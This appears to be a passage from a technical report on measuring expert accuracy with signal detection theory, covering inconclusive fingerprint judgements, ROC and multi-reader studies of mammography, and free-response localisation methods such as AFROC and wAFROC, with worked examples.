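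This sequence is suggestive, but the experiment compared different people at one point in time and did not follow anyone as they learned. With eight and nine trainees, a modest difference between groups could easily go unnoticed, and trainees who found the work difficult may have left before reaching three years. A short course may also help a little. According to Claydon (2023), in *Fingerprint Comparison Expertise*, Stevenage and Pitfield taught students the method that examiners use, and those students scored 86.4%, compared with 82.2% for untrained students and 99.5% for examiners. Because these are overall percentages, they do not separate sensitivity from bias.

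Genuine crime-scene prints have a disadvantage too, because their true source is uncertain, as Thompson, Tangen and Searston (2014) acknowledge in *Understanding expertise and non-analytic cognition in fingerprint discriminations made by humans*. If the police matched a print to the wrong person, an examiner who spots the mistake is marked wrong. Simulated prints avoid this problem but may be unlike real ones, so the similar results from both experiments are more convincing than either alone.

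### How "inconclusive" answers change the error rate

The Australian experiments made everyone choose between "match" and "no match". At work, examiners can identify a print, exclude a suspect, call the comparison inconclusive, or reject the latent print as too poor in quality to be of value. *Why do latent fingerprint examiners differ in their conclusions?* (2020) explains that researchers can prove some of these conclusions wrong if they know the source of each print. For example, attributing a print to the wrong person is a false positive. A call of "inconclusive" can't be checked this way, because every pair either comes from the same finger or doesn't.

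In the best-known American study, Ulery and colleagues (2011) asked 169 examiners to compare about 100 pairs each. For the latent prints that examiners thought good enough for an identification, Claydon gives the totals with inconclusive answers included, and *Fingerprinting Error Rates Down Under* gives the totals without them. Subtracting one set from the other shows how many answers were inconclusive:

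| | Identified | Inconclusive | Excluded | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching pairs | 3,663 | 1,856 | 450 | 5,969 |
| Non-matching pairs | 6 | 455 | 3,622 | 4,083 |

The same answers produce very different error rates, depending on how a researcher scores the inconclusive ones:

| Scoring of inconclusive answers | Errors on matching pairs | Errors on non-matching pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as correct | 450 of 5,969 (7.5%) | 6 of 4,083 (0.15%) |
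| Dropped | 450 of 4,113 (10.9%) | 6 of 3,628 (0.17%) |
| Counted as errors | 2,306 of 5,969 (38.6%) | 461 of 4,083 (11.3%) |

A defence lawyer and a prosecutor could therefore use the same experiment to quote error rates for non-matching pairs that differ by a factor of more than 70.

Signal detection theory offers a way to use the inconclusive answers without calling them right or wrong. An examiner with three possible answers has two criteria on the same scale of resemblance. They identify pairs above the upper criterion, exclude pairs below the lower one, and answer "inconclusive" in between. Each criterion gives its own hit rate and false-alarm rate:

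- Upper criterion, where only an identification counts as "match": hit rate 61.4%, false-alarm rate 0.15%, d′ = 3.26
- Lower criterion, where anything short of an exclusion counts as "match": hit rate 92.5%, false-alarm rate 11.3%, d′ = 2.65

The difference between the two d′ values suggests that the match curve is about one and a half times as wide as the non-match curve, but this estimate is rough because it pools many examiners and pairs. Dropping the inconclusive answers gives a d′ of 4.17, higher than at either criterion, because it removes the pairs examiners found hardest.

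Examiners also set different criteria. Claydon reports that individual examiners in the American study correctly identified between 29% and 94% of matching pairs. An examiner who answers "inconclusive" to all but the clearest pairs will make very few provable errors, and will look excellent if the analysis drops the inconclusive answers.

### The dispute over scoring

Dror and Scurich (2020) argued that some inconclusive answers are mistakes, and that studies that ignore these mistakes report distorted error rates. They distinguished inconclusive evidence, meaning a pair of prints that is difficult to classify, from an inconclusive decision, which is the examiner's answer. Biedermann and Kotsoglou rejected their argument in a reply.

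In *Inconclusives and Error Rates in Forensic Science* (2022), Arkes and Koehler used signal detection theory and concluded that researchers can leave inconclusive answers out of the error rate. People who share this view argue that an examiner who answers "inconclusive" has not said whether the prints match, so there is no claim to compare with the truth. Calling the answer a mistake requires deciding what the examiner should have said, which depends on how much evidence is enough. Arkes and Koehler doubt that anyone can settle that.

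Scurich, and later Sinha and Gutierrez, replied by pointing out how often examiners answer "inconclusive" in tests of firearms evidence, where they decide whether a particular gun fired a bullet. In some of these studies, more than half of the answers were inconclusive. Morrison's reply, *A plague on both your houses* (2022), sided with neither camp. Arkes and Koehler answered Dror in *Inconclusives Are Not Errors* and published rejoinders to the other critics in 2023.

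CSAFE, an American research centre for forensic statistics, says that most published error rates are misleadingly low because they count inconclusive answers in the total number of comparisons but never as errors. This has the same effect as the "counted as correct" row in the table above, whatever the researchers intended.

Examiners' habits in answering "inconclusive" make the problem worse. *Treatment of inconclusives in the AFTE range of conclusions*, a review of firearms studies, found that the rate of inconclusive answers differs greatly between regions with different training. In some regions, examiners give this answer more often when the items come from different sources than when they come from the same one. The American fingerprint examiners did the reverse, answering "inconclusive" to 31% of matching pairs and 11% of non-matching ones. In both cases, dropping the inconclusive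 answers discards information about whether the items match.

In the experiment with noisy prints, examiners said informally that the images held too little detail for an identification, but when they had to choose, they were right 87.2% of the time. Examiners probably also have usable evidence in some of the cases they call inconclusive in ordinary work, which gives Dror and Scurich's argument some support. This does not mean they should have declared a match, because 87% is far too low a standard for sending someone to prison. Arkes and Koehler are therefore right that an examiner may have good reason to hold back, but a researcher who drops inconclusive answers cannot tell good judgement from a lack of skill.

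A study can avoid much of the dispute by reporting identifications, exclusions and inconclusive answers separately for matching and non-matching pairs, so that readers can calculate any rate they want. It can also ask participants who answer "inconclusive" which way they lean and how sure they are, to recover the evidence that answer leaves out. The same applies when people checking an AI agent's work can answer "insufficient information".

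## Radiologists reading mammograms: confidence ratings and ROC curves

When fingerprint examiners could answer "inconclusive", their three possible answers gave two points on an ROC curve instead of one. Radiology researchers get more points by asking radiologists to rate how suspicious each image looks on a scale with several steps, and they use the ratings to trace most of the curve. Many of these studies use mammograms, which are X-ray images of the breast. In a screening programme, the radiologist looks at mammograms from women without symptoms and decides whom to recall for more tests. A recall is a flag, a mammogram from a woman with cancer is a faulty item, and a mammogram from a woman without cancer is a clean one.

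### Why one pair of rates cannot rank radiologists

Medical studies usually report each reader's hit rate and specificity, which is the share of clean items that the reader accepts. Specificity equals one minus the false-alarm rate. The hit rate and specificity both depend on the reader's threshold, which *Saving Women's Lives* (National Academies, 2005) traces to the visual clues that each radiologist uses to tell abnormal tissue from normal variation.

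In one national sample of American radiologists, hit rates differed by at least 40 percentage points, and the rates at which they recommended biopsies for women without cancer differed by at least 45 points. The areas under their ROC curves (AUCs) differed by up to 11 points. Differences in threshold therefore account for much of the spread, but 11 points is still a real difference in ability. Given one mammogram with cancer and one without, a reader with an AUC of 0.95 would pick the wrong one as showing cancer 5 times in 100, and a reader with an AUC of 0.84 would do so 16 times.

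In a study in Spain, *Association between Radiologists' Experience and Accuracy in Interpreting Screening Mammograms* (2008), Molins, Macià and colleagues gave 28 radiologists the same 200 mammograms. Thirty came from women with cancer, and 170 from women who were still free of it two years later. The radiologists' hit rates ranged from 63% to 97% and their false-alarm rates from 15% to 66%, and readers with more hits often had more false alarms. When one reader has more of both than another, we can't tell from the two rates alone which reader is better at distinguishing mammograms of women with cancer from those of women without it.

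### How a rating study works

1. The researchers collect images for which they know the truth, from a biopsy if there was cancer and from later clear examinations if there wasn't.
2. Each reader rates every image on a scale of suspicion.
3. The researchers count only the highest rating as a flag and work out the hit rate and false-alarm rate. This gives the point for a very strict criterion.
4. They count the top two ratings as flags, then the top three, and so on. A scale with five steps gives four points.
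5. They plot the points and join them up, starting from the corner where the reader flags nothing and ending at the corner where the reader flags everything.

One session therefore shows what the reader would have done with several different thresholds.

The Spanish radiologists used BI-RADS, a standard scale for reporting mammograms. Categories I and II mean that there is nothing to worry about, III means a finding that is probably benign, 0 means that the radiologist needs more images, IV means suspicious, and V means that cancer is very likely. Molins and colleagues counted III and everything above it as a recall. Their counts for all 28 readers give four points:

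| Ratings counted as a flag | Cancers flagged (hit rate) | Clean mammograms flagged (false-alarm rate) | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| V only | 17.3% | 0.4% | 1.73 |
| IV and V | 56.2% | 6.6% | 1.66 |
| 0, IV and V | 74.2% | 16.2% | 1.64 |
| III, 0, IV and V | 84.2% | 36.4% | 1.35 |

Joining these points with straight lines gives an AUC of 0.83. That figure is rough because it pools ratings from 28 readers who may have understood the categories differently. Researchers normally calculate an AUC for each reader and then average the AUCs.

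A researcher can also calculate the area directly from the ratings, without drawing a graph. *Tutorial on Reader Study Designs and MRMC Analysis* (Gallas, 2022) describes a method that compares every cancer image with every clean one. A pair scores 1 if the reader gave the cancer image the higher rating, 0 if the reader gave it the lower one, and 0.5 if the ratings tied. The average score equals the area under the straight lines joining the ROC points. With 30 cancer images and 170 clean ones, each reader contributes 5,100 pairs.

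Joining the points of a curved ROC with straight lines tends to underestimate its area, especially when the rating scale has few steps, because the lines run below the curve. The alternative is to fit a smooth curve. Morris, Pepe and Barlow (2010), in *Contrasting Two Frameworks for ROC Analysis of Ordinal Ratings*, compare two ways to do this. Ordinal regression, the standard method, models the ratings and derives the curve from them, while the newer method models the ROC curve directly.

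Gallas, who works at the US Food and Drug Administration, recommends that researchers running a rating study ask doctors first for the yes-or-no decision they would make in the clinic, and then for a score. He advises researchers to provide a scoring guide, to reassure doctors that the study isn't evaluating them, and not to ask for probabilities, because the scores only need to put the cases in order.

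BI-RADS categories are less suitable as confidence ratings because radiologists use them to tell other doctors what to do next, which is not quite the same as rating how suspicious the image looks. Categories I and II are separate only for reporting purposes. Some radiologists use only I, II and 0 when screening, which gives a three-point scale at best.

### What happens to d′ when the faulty curve is wider

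In the table of Spanish readings, d′ rises from 1.35 to 1.73 as the criterion becomes stricter. The readers and images are the same in every row, so ability can't have changed. The equal-variance model predicts the same d′ in every row, so it doesn't fit these data.

One likely reason is that cancers vary more in appearance than healthy breasts do. Some cancers are obvious and others are almost invisible, which makes the curve for faulty items wider than the curve for clean ones. Suppose clean items have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and faulty items have a mean and standard deviation of 1.25. A reader with a criterion at 0 flags half the clean items and catches 84.1% of the faulty ones, because the criterion is one faulty standard deviation below the faulty mean. With the criterion at 2, which is 0.6 faulty standard deviations above the faulty mean, the reader flags 2.3% of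 the clean items and catches 27.4% of the faulty ones.

| Criterion | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | z(H) | z(F) | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84.1% | 50.0% | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 57.9% | 15.9% | 0.2 | −1.0 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 27.4% | 2.3% | −0.6 | −2.0 | 1.4 |

All three rows lie on the same ROC curve. If experts in a yes-or-no study set their criterion at 2 and novices set theirs at 0, the experts would appear to have the better eye, by 1.4 to 1.0, when the two groups were equally able. For a faulty curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and a criterion at λ, the usual formula gives:

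d′ = μ/σ + λ(1 − 1/σ)

The second term disappears only when σ is 1, and it can be used to estimate how much of a gap between two groups could come from caution. The Australian fingerprint examiners had a d′ of 3.88 against the students' 0.53, and their criterion was about 2.6 units stricter. If the match curve were one and a half times as wide as the non-match curve, as the American data suggested, the stricter criterion would account for about 0.9 of the examiners' lead in d′, leaving about 2.4.

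Researchers can check for unequal widths by plotting z(H) against z(F) for each point. The points should fall on a straight line with a slope of 1/σ, which is 0.8 in the example. The Spanish counts give a slope of about 0.84, so the cancer curve is perhaps 1.2 times as wide as the clean one, although pooling different readers may have distorted this. The AUC allows for the width directly:

AUC = Φ(μ/√(1 + σ²))

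The area under the curve (AUC) in the example is 0.78, wherever the reader puts the criterion. Some researchers convert this area into a distance, d_a = √2 × z(AUC), which is 1.10 here. d_a equals d′ when the two distributions are equally wide.

### Experience and reading volume

Barlow, Chi and colleagues (2004), in *Accuracy of screening mammography interpretation by characteristics of radiologists*, tested whether radiologists who read more mammograms, or who have read them for longer, are better at it. They linked 469,512 screening mammograms, read by 124 American radiologists between 1996 and 2001, to cancer records. They found 2,402 cancers within a year of the mammogram, or about one for every 195 mammograms. The radiologists also answered a survey about their experience, annual volume and worries about malpractice claims.

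| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Accuracy in the ROC analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading more mammograms a year | Higher (P = .001) | Higher (P = .002) | No association (P = .94) |
| More years of reading mammograms | Lower (P = .001) | Lower (P = .003) | No association (P = .34) |

Barlow and colleagues found that radiologists who read more mammograms each year caught more cancers and recalled more healthy women, while those with more years of experience caught fewer cancers and recalled fewer healthy women. Neither volume nor experience was associated with accuracy when the analysis used the whole BI-RADS scale and adjusted for factors that affect a reader's threshold. Hit rates alone would have suggested that reading more mammograms makes radiologists better at detecting cancer and that long experience makes them worse. Barlow and colleagues concluded that experience and volume may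 change the threshold for calling a mammogram positive, and that requiring radiologists to read more mammograms was unlikely to improve performance overall.

The busiest radiologists might be slightly better at telling cancers from healthy tissue, as well as having a lower threshold. Compared with radiologists who read 1,000 or fewer mammograms a year, those who read over 2,000 had 1.89 times the odds of catching a cancer and 0.76 times the odds of correctly accepting a healthy woman's mammogram. If a low-volume reader had a hit rate of 75% and a false-alarm rate of 8%, these odds ratios would give a high-volume reader rates of about 85% and 10.3%, raising d′ from 2.08 to 2.30. The ROC analysis showed no sign of this advantage, but each radiologist had only about 19 cancers on average, so a small one could have gone unnoticed.

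The radiologists in Barlow's study also saw different patients. Breast density was clearly associated with accuracy (P < .001), so the adjustments for patient differences matter a great deal. Molins and colleagues avoided this problem by giving everyone the same films. They compared 21 radiologists who routinely read mammograms with seven who read them rarely or were still in training, then compared the 21 with one another. The values of d′ and c below are calculated from each group's average rates, so they have the weakness described earlier.

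| Group | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine readers | 85% | 34% | 1.44 | −0.31 |
| Occasional readers | 84% | 44% | 1.17 | −0.42 |
| Routine, over 45 years old | 81% | 32% | 1.35 | −0.21 |
| Routine, under 45 | 90% | 42% | 1.48 | −0.54 |
| Routine, over 25% of time on breast work | 86% | 35% | 1.47 | −0.35 |
| Routine, under 25% | 78% | 30% | 1.30 | −0.12 |

Routine readers caught about the same share of cancers as occasional readers, but their false-alarm rate was ten points lower. This is a difference in sensitivity, so some practice seems to help. Among routine readers, the larger differences are in the criterion, c. Older radiologists flagged less readily, as did Barlow's more experienced readers. Radiologists who spent more of their time on breast work flagged more readily, as did Barlow's high-volume readers.

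Molins and colleagues found no significant difference in hit rate or specificity between routine readers who read more than 5,000 mammograms a year and those who read fewer, and concluded that volume did not matter in this group. But they also report an average AUC of 0.92 for the higher-volume readers and 0.84 for the others, without testing the difference. With 21 readers, the gap may be due to chance, but it leaves the question open. They note that two earlier American studies found that reading more could improve performance, and that an Institute of Medicine review could not show a clear relationship between volume alone and accuracy.

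Feedback looks more promising. Radiologists who followed up the women they had recalled had higher specificity (odds ratio 1.37) and about the same hit rate after adjustment. But 18 of the 21 routine readers got feedback, so they could be compared with only three who didn't.

In later studies, too, hits and false alarms moved together. Miglioretti, Smith-Bindman and colleagues (2007), in *Radiologist Characteristics Associated With Interpretive Performance of Diagnostic Mammography*, studied 123 radiologists examining women with a breast problem. Those who had trained more recently had a lower threshold, with more hits and more false alarms. Lewis, Wells and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Radiologists' and Artificial Intelligence Performance Detecting Suspicious Microcalcifications on Screening Mammograms*, gave 35 Australian readers 30 mammograms, ten of them with cancer. Those who read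 101 to 200 cases a week caught 69% of the cancers and wrongly flagged 41% of the other mammograms, while those who read 20 or fewer caught 59% and wrongly flagged 25%. Only the difference in false alarms was statistically significant. The busier group's d′ was, if anything, lower (0.71 against 0.89), though ten cancers are too few to say much about this difference.

Some studies measure only how often radiologists recall women. *Radiologist factors influence mammography recall rates*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, describes one in which radiologists with more than 20 years of experience were 57% less likely to recall an exam. The researchers suggested increasing reading volumes to bring recall rates down. But a recall rate alone can't show whether a radiologist has better judgement or just a higher threshold for recall. The suggestion is also doubtful because Barlow's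 high-volume readers had more false alarms. Lee, who led a study of 1,223 American radiologists, made a similar point in Diagnostic Imaging's *What's Behind Screening Mammography Interpretation*. Some radiologist characteristics went with better results on one measure and worse results on another, such as more cancers detected but also more recalls.

### Readers and cases as random samples

Suppose a study finds an average AUC of 0.88 for one group of readers and 0.84 for another. A study with different readers and images might get a different result, because both the readers and the images are samples and add uncertainty. The National Academies say that a study's readers must represent all radiologists and that its images must resemble all the mammograms a clinic could produce.

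Radiologists call a study with several readers and several images a multi-reader multi-case (MRMC) study. In the most common form, every reader reads every image. One unusually misleading image will lower many readers' scores, so their results are not independent. Treating 28 readers' judgements of 200 images as 5,600 independent observations would make the results look far more certain than they are.

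A simplified example shows why adding readers is not enough. Say that the choice of images alone gives the average AUC a standard error of 0.03, and that readers' true AUCs have a standard deviation of 0.05. With five readers, the total standard error is √(0.03² + 0.05²/5), or 0.037. With 50 readers it is 0.031. No number of readers will bring it below 0.03, because all of them looked at the same images. (A full analysis also allows for particular readers finding particular images hard, which Gallas links to their training and the cases they have met.)

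Two widely used analyses were designed to compare two ways of displaying images, such as film and digital, when the same doctors read both.

- **Dorfman, Berbaum and Metz (1992)** turned one AUC into a separate number for each image. For every reader and display method, the analyst calculates the AUC from all N images, leaves out one image, and recalculates. The image's "pseudovalue" is N × (AUC with all images) − (N − 1) × (AUC without this one). If the AUC is 0.830 with 200 images and 0.832 without a certain image, that image gets 200 × 0.830 − 199 × 0.832 = 0.43, a low value, because including it hurt the reader's score. The analyst then puts the pseudovalues through an analysis of variance with three factors (display method, reader and image), which separates variation between readers and images from the difference between methods.
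- **Obuchowski and Rockette (1995)** left each AUC whole and analysed a table with one row per reader and one column per display method. Because the same images lie behind every number in the table, the errors are correlated. The analysis estimates three covariances: for one reader using two methods, for two readers using one method, and for two readers using different methods. It then adjusts the significance test for them.

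Gallas shows that both methods can be rewritten in terms of the same variance components, so they do much the same thing. A researcher who ignores variation between readers can draw conclusions only about the readers who took part.

Comparing experts with novices is harder than comparing two displays because nobody can be in both groups. When the same people read with both displays, a good reader raises both averages, so much of that reader's advantage cancels out. Gallas warns that studies without this pairing need more readers, more cases and more readings. To reduce the workload, he recommends splitting readers and images into blocks and having each reader see only the images in their own block. This gives a more precise result for the same number of readings, but it needs more images in total. His rules of thumb are at least 20 images of each kind per reader and at least three readers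 per image. The Australian study had ten cancers per reader, half the recommended minimum.

Researchers can use a pilot study to estimate the variance components and then predict how precise a larger study would be. Gallas uses one in which 21 specialists judged photographs of the cervix from the same 20 women. The specialists made 420 readings, but only four of the women had the disease. Adding more specialists would have done little to reduce the uncertainty that comes from sampling only four women with the disease.

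### Objections to the area under the curve

The AUC averages performance over every possible criterion, including many that no screening programme would use, such as one that leads a radiologist to recall four in five healthy women. In the Spanish data, about 70% of the 0.83 area comes from false-alarm rates above 36%, beyond the loosest cut-point on the scale, where the curve is only a straight line that the method draws to the corner.

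Defenders of the AUC reply that it is meant to measure ability apart from the choice of criterion, so it shouldn't favour the criteria in use. If every reader's clean and faulty curves were normal and equally wide, the reader with the larger area would have a higher hit rate at every false-alarm rate, so including the irrelevant parts of the graph wouldn't change the ranking.

When the widths differ, however, two ROC curves can cross. Reviewer A from the first worked example, with equal widths and a d′ of 1.095, has an AUC of 0.78, as does the reader whose faulty items have mean 1.25 and standard deviation 1.25. If both flag only 2.3% of clean items, A catches 18% of the faulty ones and the other reader catches 27%. If both flag half of the clean items, A catches slightly more, 86% against 84%. The curves cross at a false-alarm rate of about 32%. An employer who needs a very cautious reviewer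 would do better with the second reader, even though the two AUCs are the same.

One remedy is the partial area, which counts only the relevant part of the curve, such as false-alarm rates below some limit. For the pooled Spanish readings, the partial area up to a false-alarm rate of 16.2% corresponds to an average hit rate of 53% over that range. Partial areas are less precise because they use less of the data, and researchers who choose the limits after seeing the results can pick the ones that favour their conclusion. Partial areas can also make the gap between two groups look much larger. Molins and colleagues also report AUC90, which appears to cover only hit rates above 90%. It was 0.51 for readers who got feedback and 0.35 for those who didn't, while the full areas were 0.86 and 0.81.

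Another remedy is to specify how bad false alarms are compared with misses. *The reproducibility of changes in diagnostic figures of merit* compares the AUC with expected utility, which is the hit rate minus a weighted false-alarm rate, taken at the point on the reader's curve where this difference is largest. If the false-alarm rate has a weight of three, the best Reviewer A can achieve is 0.14, and the reader with the wider faulty curve can achieve 0.23. The weight is hard to agree on, since a woman who goes through an unnecessary biopsy may choose a different one from a health service short of radiologists.

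Even a perfect ROC curve doesn't show which point on it matches the reader's actual decisions. A radiologist who always rates cancers above healthy breasts, but recalls no one, has an AUC of 1 and misses every cancer. Researchers should therefore report the operating point, which is the hit rate and false-alarm rate of those decisions, alongside the area. Gallas's two-step question collects the data for both. Standards for working radiologists have also moved toward judging the two rates together. AuntMinnie's *Defining mammography skill depends on how it's measured* describes how six breast specialists set minimum standards by considering combinations of hit rate and specificity.

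The operating point needs to be fixed before the test. Lewis and colleagues compared their readers with an AI program that scores each mammogram for cancer. They tried several cut-offs on the 30 test cases and chose the one that worked best. At that cut-off, they reported, the program flagged 80% of cancers and wrongly flagged 25% of the other mammograms, while the readers flagged 63% and 32% respectively. The researchers used the correct answers to choose the program's cut-off, but the radiologists had to choose their own without them.

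## Radiologists marking where the lesion is: free-response methods

The ROC studies in the previous section collected one rating for each mammogram. Suppose a radiologist overlooks a small cancer but mistakes a harmless shadow elsewhere in the same breast for one. She gives the mammogram a high rating, and because the woman does have cancer, the researchers record a hit. But a surgeon who relied on her report would take a sample from the wrong place. *The FROC paradigm*, a chapter of Dev Chakraborty's online textbook on reader studies, describes such a hit as being right for the wrong reason. These hits add noise, so researchers need more images to detect a real difference between readers.

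*Radiologist Self-training*, a study of radiologists who read test sets of mammograms, gives an idea of how often this happens. In one group, radiologists reading in clinics flagged 74.5% of the women with cancer but correctly located only 63.5% of the cancers. In workshops, the figures were 73.5% and 59.2%. Some of the gap could come from women with more than one cancer, since a reader who finds one of two cancers has flagged the woman but located only half of her cancers.

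A single rating loses no information when the disease has no particular location. Chakraborty's example is diffuse interstitial lung disease, which spreads through the lung tissue, so a radiologist who sees it cannot point to the wrong spot. Tumours do have a location, and researchers who study them have three ways of asking radiologists for it.

### Three methods that ask for a location

| Method | What the reader does | Where it fits |
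|---|---|---|
| Location ROC (LROC) | Rates the whole image and marks the one most suspicious place | Images with no more than one lesion |
| Region of interest (ROI) | Rates every region of an image that the researcher divided up beforehand | Tasks where the right region is precise enough |
| Free-response ROC (FROC) | Marks and rates every place suspicious enough to report | Images with any number of lesions, or none |

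In an LROC study, the reader must mark a place on every image, even one that looks clean. A hit requires a high enough rating and a mark in the right place. In a typical example, *Examining the Influence of Digital Phantom Models in Virtual Imaging Trials*, observers looked for a single 3 mm sphere in simulated breast images, half of which contained one. The method suits this task because each image contained at most one lesion, but a reader who sees two lesions in a real patient cannot report the second.

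The ROI method allows several lesions, but a reader who suspects a harmless spot still gets a hit if the real lesion lies in the same region. The reader must also rate regions they would never have considered suspicious.

The free-response method is the closest to clinical work because the radiologist doesn't know in advance how many lesions there are and has to decide how many places to mark. Chakraborty estimates that about 90% of American screening mammograms get no marks. Of those that do, about 90% get one mark and most of the rest get two.

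### How a free-response study works

Free-response methods come from hearing research. In 1961, Egan, Greenburg and Schulman asked listeners to press a button whenever they heard a faint tone in noise, without telling them how many tones to expect. Bunch and colleagues ran the first such study with X-rays in the late 1970s, and Chakraborty regards it as a template for later studies.

They drilled 10 to 20 small holes at random places in each of ten Teflon sheets, covered the sheets with a plastic block to make the holes harder to see, and X-rayed them. They chose the exposure so that observers would find about half the holes. The observers knew only that a sheet could have from 0 to 30 holes. On a transparent overlay, they marked each hole they thought they saw and rated it from 1 (least likely to be a hole) to 4 (most likely).

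The lowest rating on a free-response scale, 1, means there is a slight chance that the marked place is a lesion. If it meant "definitely not a lesion", the reader would have to mark every healthy part of the image with a 1. A reader who thinks an image has no lesions leaves it unmarked.

Next, the researchers compare each mark with the true lesion locations. A mark within a set distance of a lesion, called the acceptance radius, is a correct localization, and any other mark is a false mark. Bunch and colleagues used a radius of about 1 mm. Chakraborty suggests picturing two touching coins, each as wide as the lesion, and using the distance between their centres, so a mark within 10 mm of the centre of a 10 mm lesion counts. The study with 3 mm spheres used a stricter limit of 2 mm, the radius of the sphere plus half a millimetre for slips of the hand. Chakraborty advises against a rigid rule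 and would ask an independent radiologist to settle doubtful marks. A study of text or action logs would need its own rule.

The researchers then calculate two rates, counting only marks at or above a chosen rating:

- **Lesion localization fraction** = lesions correctly marked ÷ all lesions
- **False marks per case** = false marks ÷ all images, clean and faulty

If 21 images contain 40 lesions, and a reader correctly marks 30 of them and makes 35 false marks, the lesion localization fraction is 75% and there are 1.67 false marks per case. Each cut-off on the rating scale gives one such pair of rates, as in an ROC study. The FROC curve plots the lesion localization fraction against false marks per case.

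### Where the FROC curve ends

An ROC curve always ends in the top right corner, where both rates are 100%. The vertical axis of the FROC curve also stops at 100%, but its horizontal axis has no upper limit because a reader can make any number of false marks on one image.

Readers mark only places that look at least slightly like a lesion, so even with a very loose criterion they run out of places to mark long before they cover the image. Chakraborty's 1989 model of free-response data predicted instead that a reader who kept loosening the criterion would add marks until they covered the image, and he believed this until about 2004.

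Researchers cannot work out how much further a reader's curve would have gone if the reader had marked more places. In *Empirical plots from FROC data*, another chapter of the textbook, Chakraborty explains that researchers can see which lesions a reader left unmarked, because they know where the lesions are. But only the reader knows how many harmless places they considered and rejected. The last point on the curve therefore depends on the reader's caution as well as their ability to spot lesions.

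This makes the area under the FROC curve a bad way to rank readers. Chakraborty's *FROC vs. wAFROC* compares two simulated readers, the second of whom is better at telling lesions from harmless places but much more cautious. The first reader's curve ends at 0.826 false marks per case and 59.0% of lesions marked, and the second's ends at 0.049 and 39.8%. The area under the first curve is at least 0.24, because the curve bows above a straight line from the origin to its end. The area under the second is at most 0.02, because the curve fits inside a rectangle of that area. The worse reader therefore gets more than ten times the area, just by marking more places.

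The FROC curve's false-mark axis has no upper limit, so some researchers measure the area under the curve only up to a chosen number of false marks. Chakraborty finds none of the workarounds satisfactory and says that nobody should use the FROC curve to quantify performance. In *The FROC should not be used to measure performance*, he expects this advice to surprise most researchers familiar with the field.

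### The AFROC and JAFROC

The alternative FROC (AFROC) curve keeps the lesion localization fraction on the vertical axis, but its horizontal axis is the false-alarm rate, meaning the share of clean images with at least one mark at or above the chosen rating. Ten false marks on a clean image therefore count the same as one, and false marks on faulty images don't count at all. Both axes now run from 0 to 100%, and a straight line joins the reader's last point to the top right corner.

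The area under this curve is the probability that a lesion gets a higher rating than any mark on a clean image, as Chakraborty explains in *Meanings of FROC figures of merit*. To calculate it, a researcher compares every lesion with every clean image, as for an ordinary AUC. A missed lesion and an unmarked clean image both get the lowest possible rating, so they tie and the pair scores 0.5.

Unlike an ROC area of 0.5, an AFROC area of 0.5 does not mean chance performance. A reader who marks nothing scores 0.5 because every comparison is a tie, while a reader who confidently marks clean images and misses the lesions scores close to zero. The usable scale runs from 0 to 1 instead of from 0.5 to 1, so differences between readers tend to be larger than in ROC area. Chakraborty compares this to measuring a change in temperature in Fahrenheit instead of Celsius. A lead of 0.06 in AFROC area is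 therefore less impressive than the same lead in ROC area.

Jackknife AFROC analysis, or JAFROC, uses the AFROC area as its figure of merit and tests differences with the leave-one-image-out method of Dorfman, Berbaum and Metz, described in the previous section. JAFROC was also the name of a Windows program, which the *RJafroc* package has since replaced. A variant of the analysis also counts false marks on images with lesions. *Extracolonic Findings*, a study of low-dose CT scans, used this variant for one analysis because very few of its scans were normal.

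Chakraborty (2002), in *Comparison of free-response and ROC analyses in modality comparison studies involving lesion localization*, found that AFROC analysis had more statistical power than ROC analysis, so it was more likely to detect a real difference. He thought this was mainly because ROC analysis gives readers credit for marks in the wrong place.

Location scores may also be steadier when readers change their criterion. In *Radiologists' Performance at Reduced Recall Rates in Mammography*, five radiologists read mammograms with no limit on recalls, then with a limit of 15%, then 10%. The whole-case AUC differed significantly between the three conditions (P = .003), although a good measure of ability should not change with the criterion. The location-based JAFROC score did not differ significantly (P = .40), but with only five readers, the study could have missed a real change.

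### Weighting the lesions in an image

The AFROC area counts every lesion equally, so an image with five lesions has five times the influence of an image with one. A study could then turn on a few patients with many lesions. In 2004, Chakraborty and Berbaum proposed a weighted version, in which the weights of the lesions in each image add up to one:

wAFROC = [1/(K₁ × K₂)] × Σᵢ Σⱼ Σₗ Wⱼₗ × ψ(Fᵢ, zⱼₗ)

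- K₁ is the number of clean images, and K₂ is the number of faulty images.
- Fᵢ is the highest rating of any mark on clean image i.
- zⱼₗ is the rating of lesion l in faulty image j.
- Wⱼₗ is the weight of that lesion.
- ψ is 1 if the lesion's rating is higher than Fᵢ, 0.5 if the two are equal, and 0 if it is lower.

The weights can reflect how much each lesion matters to the patient. In *Analyzing FROC data*, however, Chakraborty recommends equal weights unless there are strong clinical reasons for unequal ones. With equal weights, each of three lesions in an image has a weight of ⅓.

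### Two readers with the same whole-case score

Suppose that two readers, D and E, look at the same four images and rate each mark from 1 to 100.

| Image | Lesions | Reader D | Reader E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean 1 | 0 | No marks | No marks |
| Clean 2 | 0 | False mark rated 40 | False mark rated 40 |
| Faulty 1 | 1 | Finds the lesion, rated 70 | Misses the lesion, makes a false mark rated 70 |
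| Faulty 2 | 3 | Finds two lesions, rated 90 and 60 | Finds one lesion, rated 90 |

For whole-case scoring, the researcher takes the highest rating on each image. For both readers, these are 70 and 90 on the two faulty images and 40 on one clean image, with no rating on the other. Every faulty image ranks above every clean one, so both readers get a perfect AUC of 1.

For the weighted AFROC, the researcher compares each lesion with both clean images. A lesion rated above 40 outranks both and scores 2. A missed lesion ties with the unmarked clean image and ranks below the marked one, so it scores 0.5.

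- **Reader D:** Faulty 1 contributes 2. Faulty 2 contributes ⅓ × (2 + 2 + 0.5) = 1.5. The total is 3.5, and dividing by K₁ × K₂ = 4 gives 0.875.
- **Reader E:** Faulty 1 contributes 0.5. Faulty 2 contributes ⅓ × (2 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 1. The total is 1.5, which gives 0.375.

E would have scored 0.5 by marking nothing. E's false mark on the second clean image outranks three missed lesions, which lowers the score more than the one lesion E found raises it.

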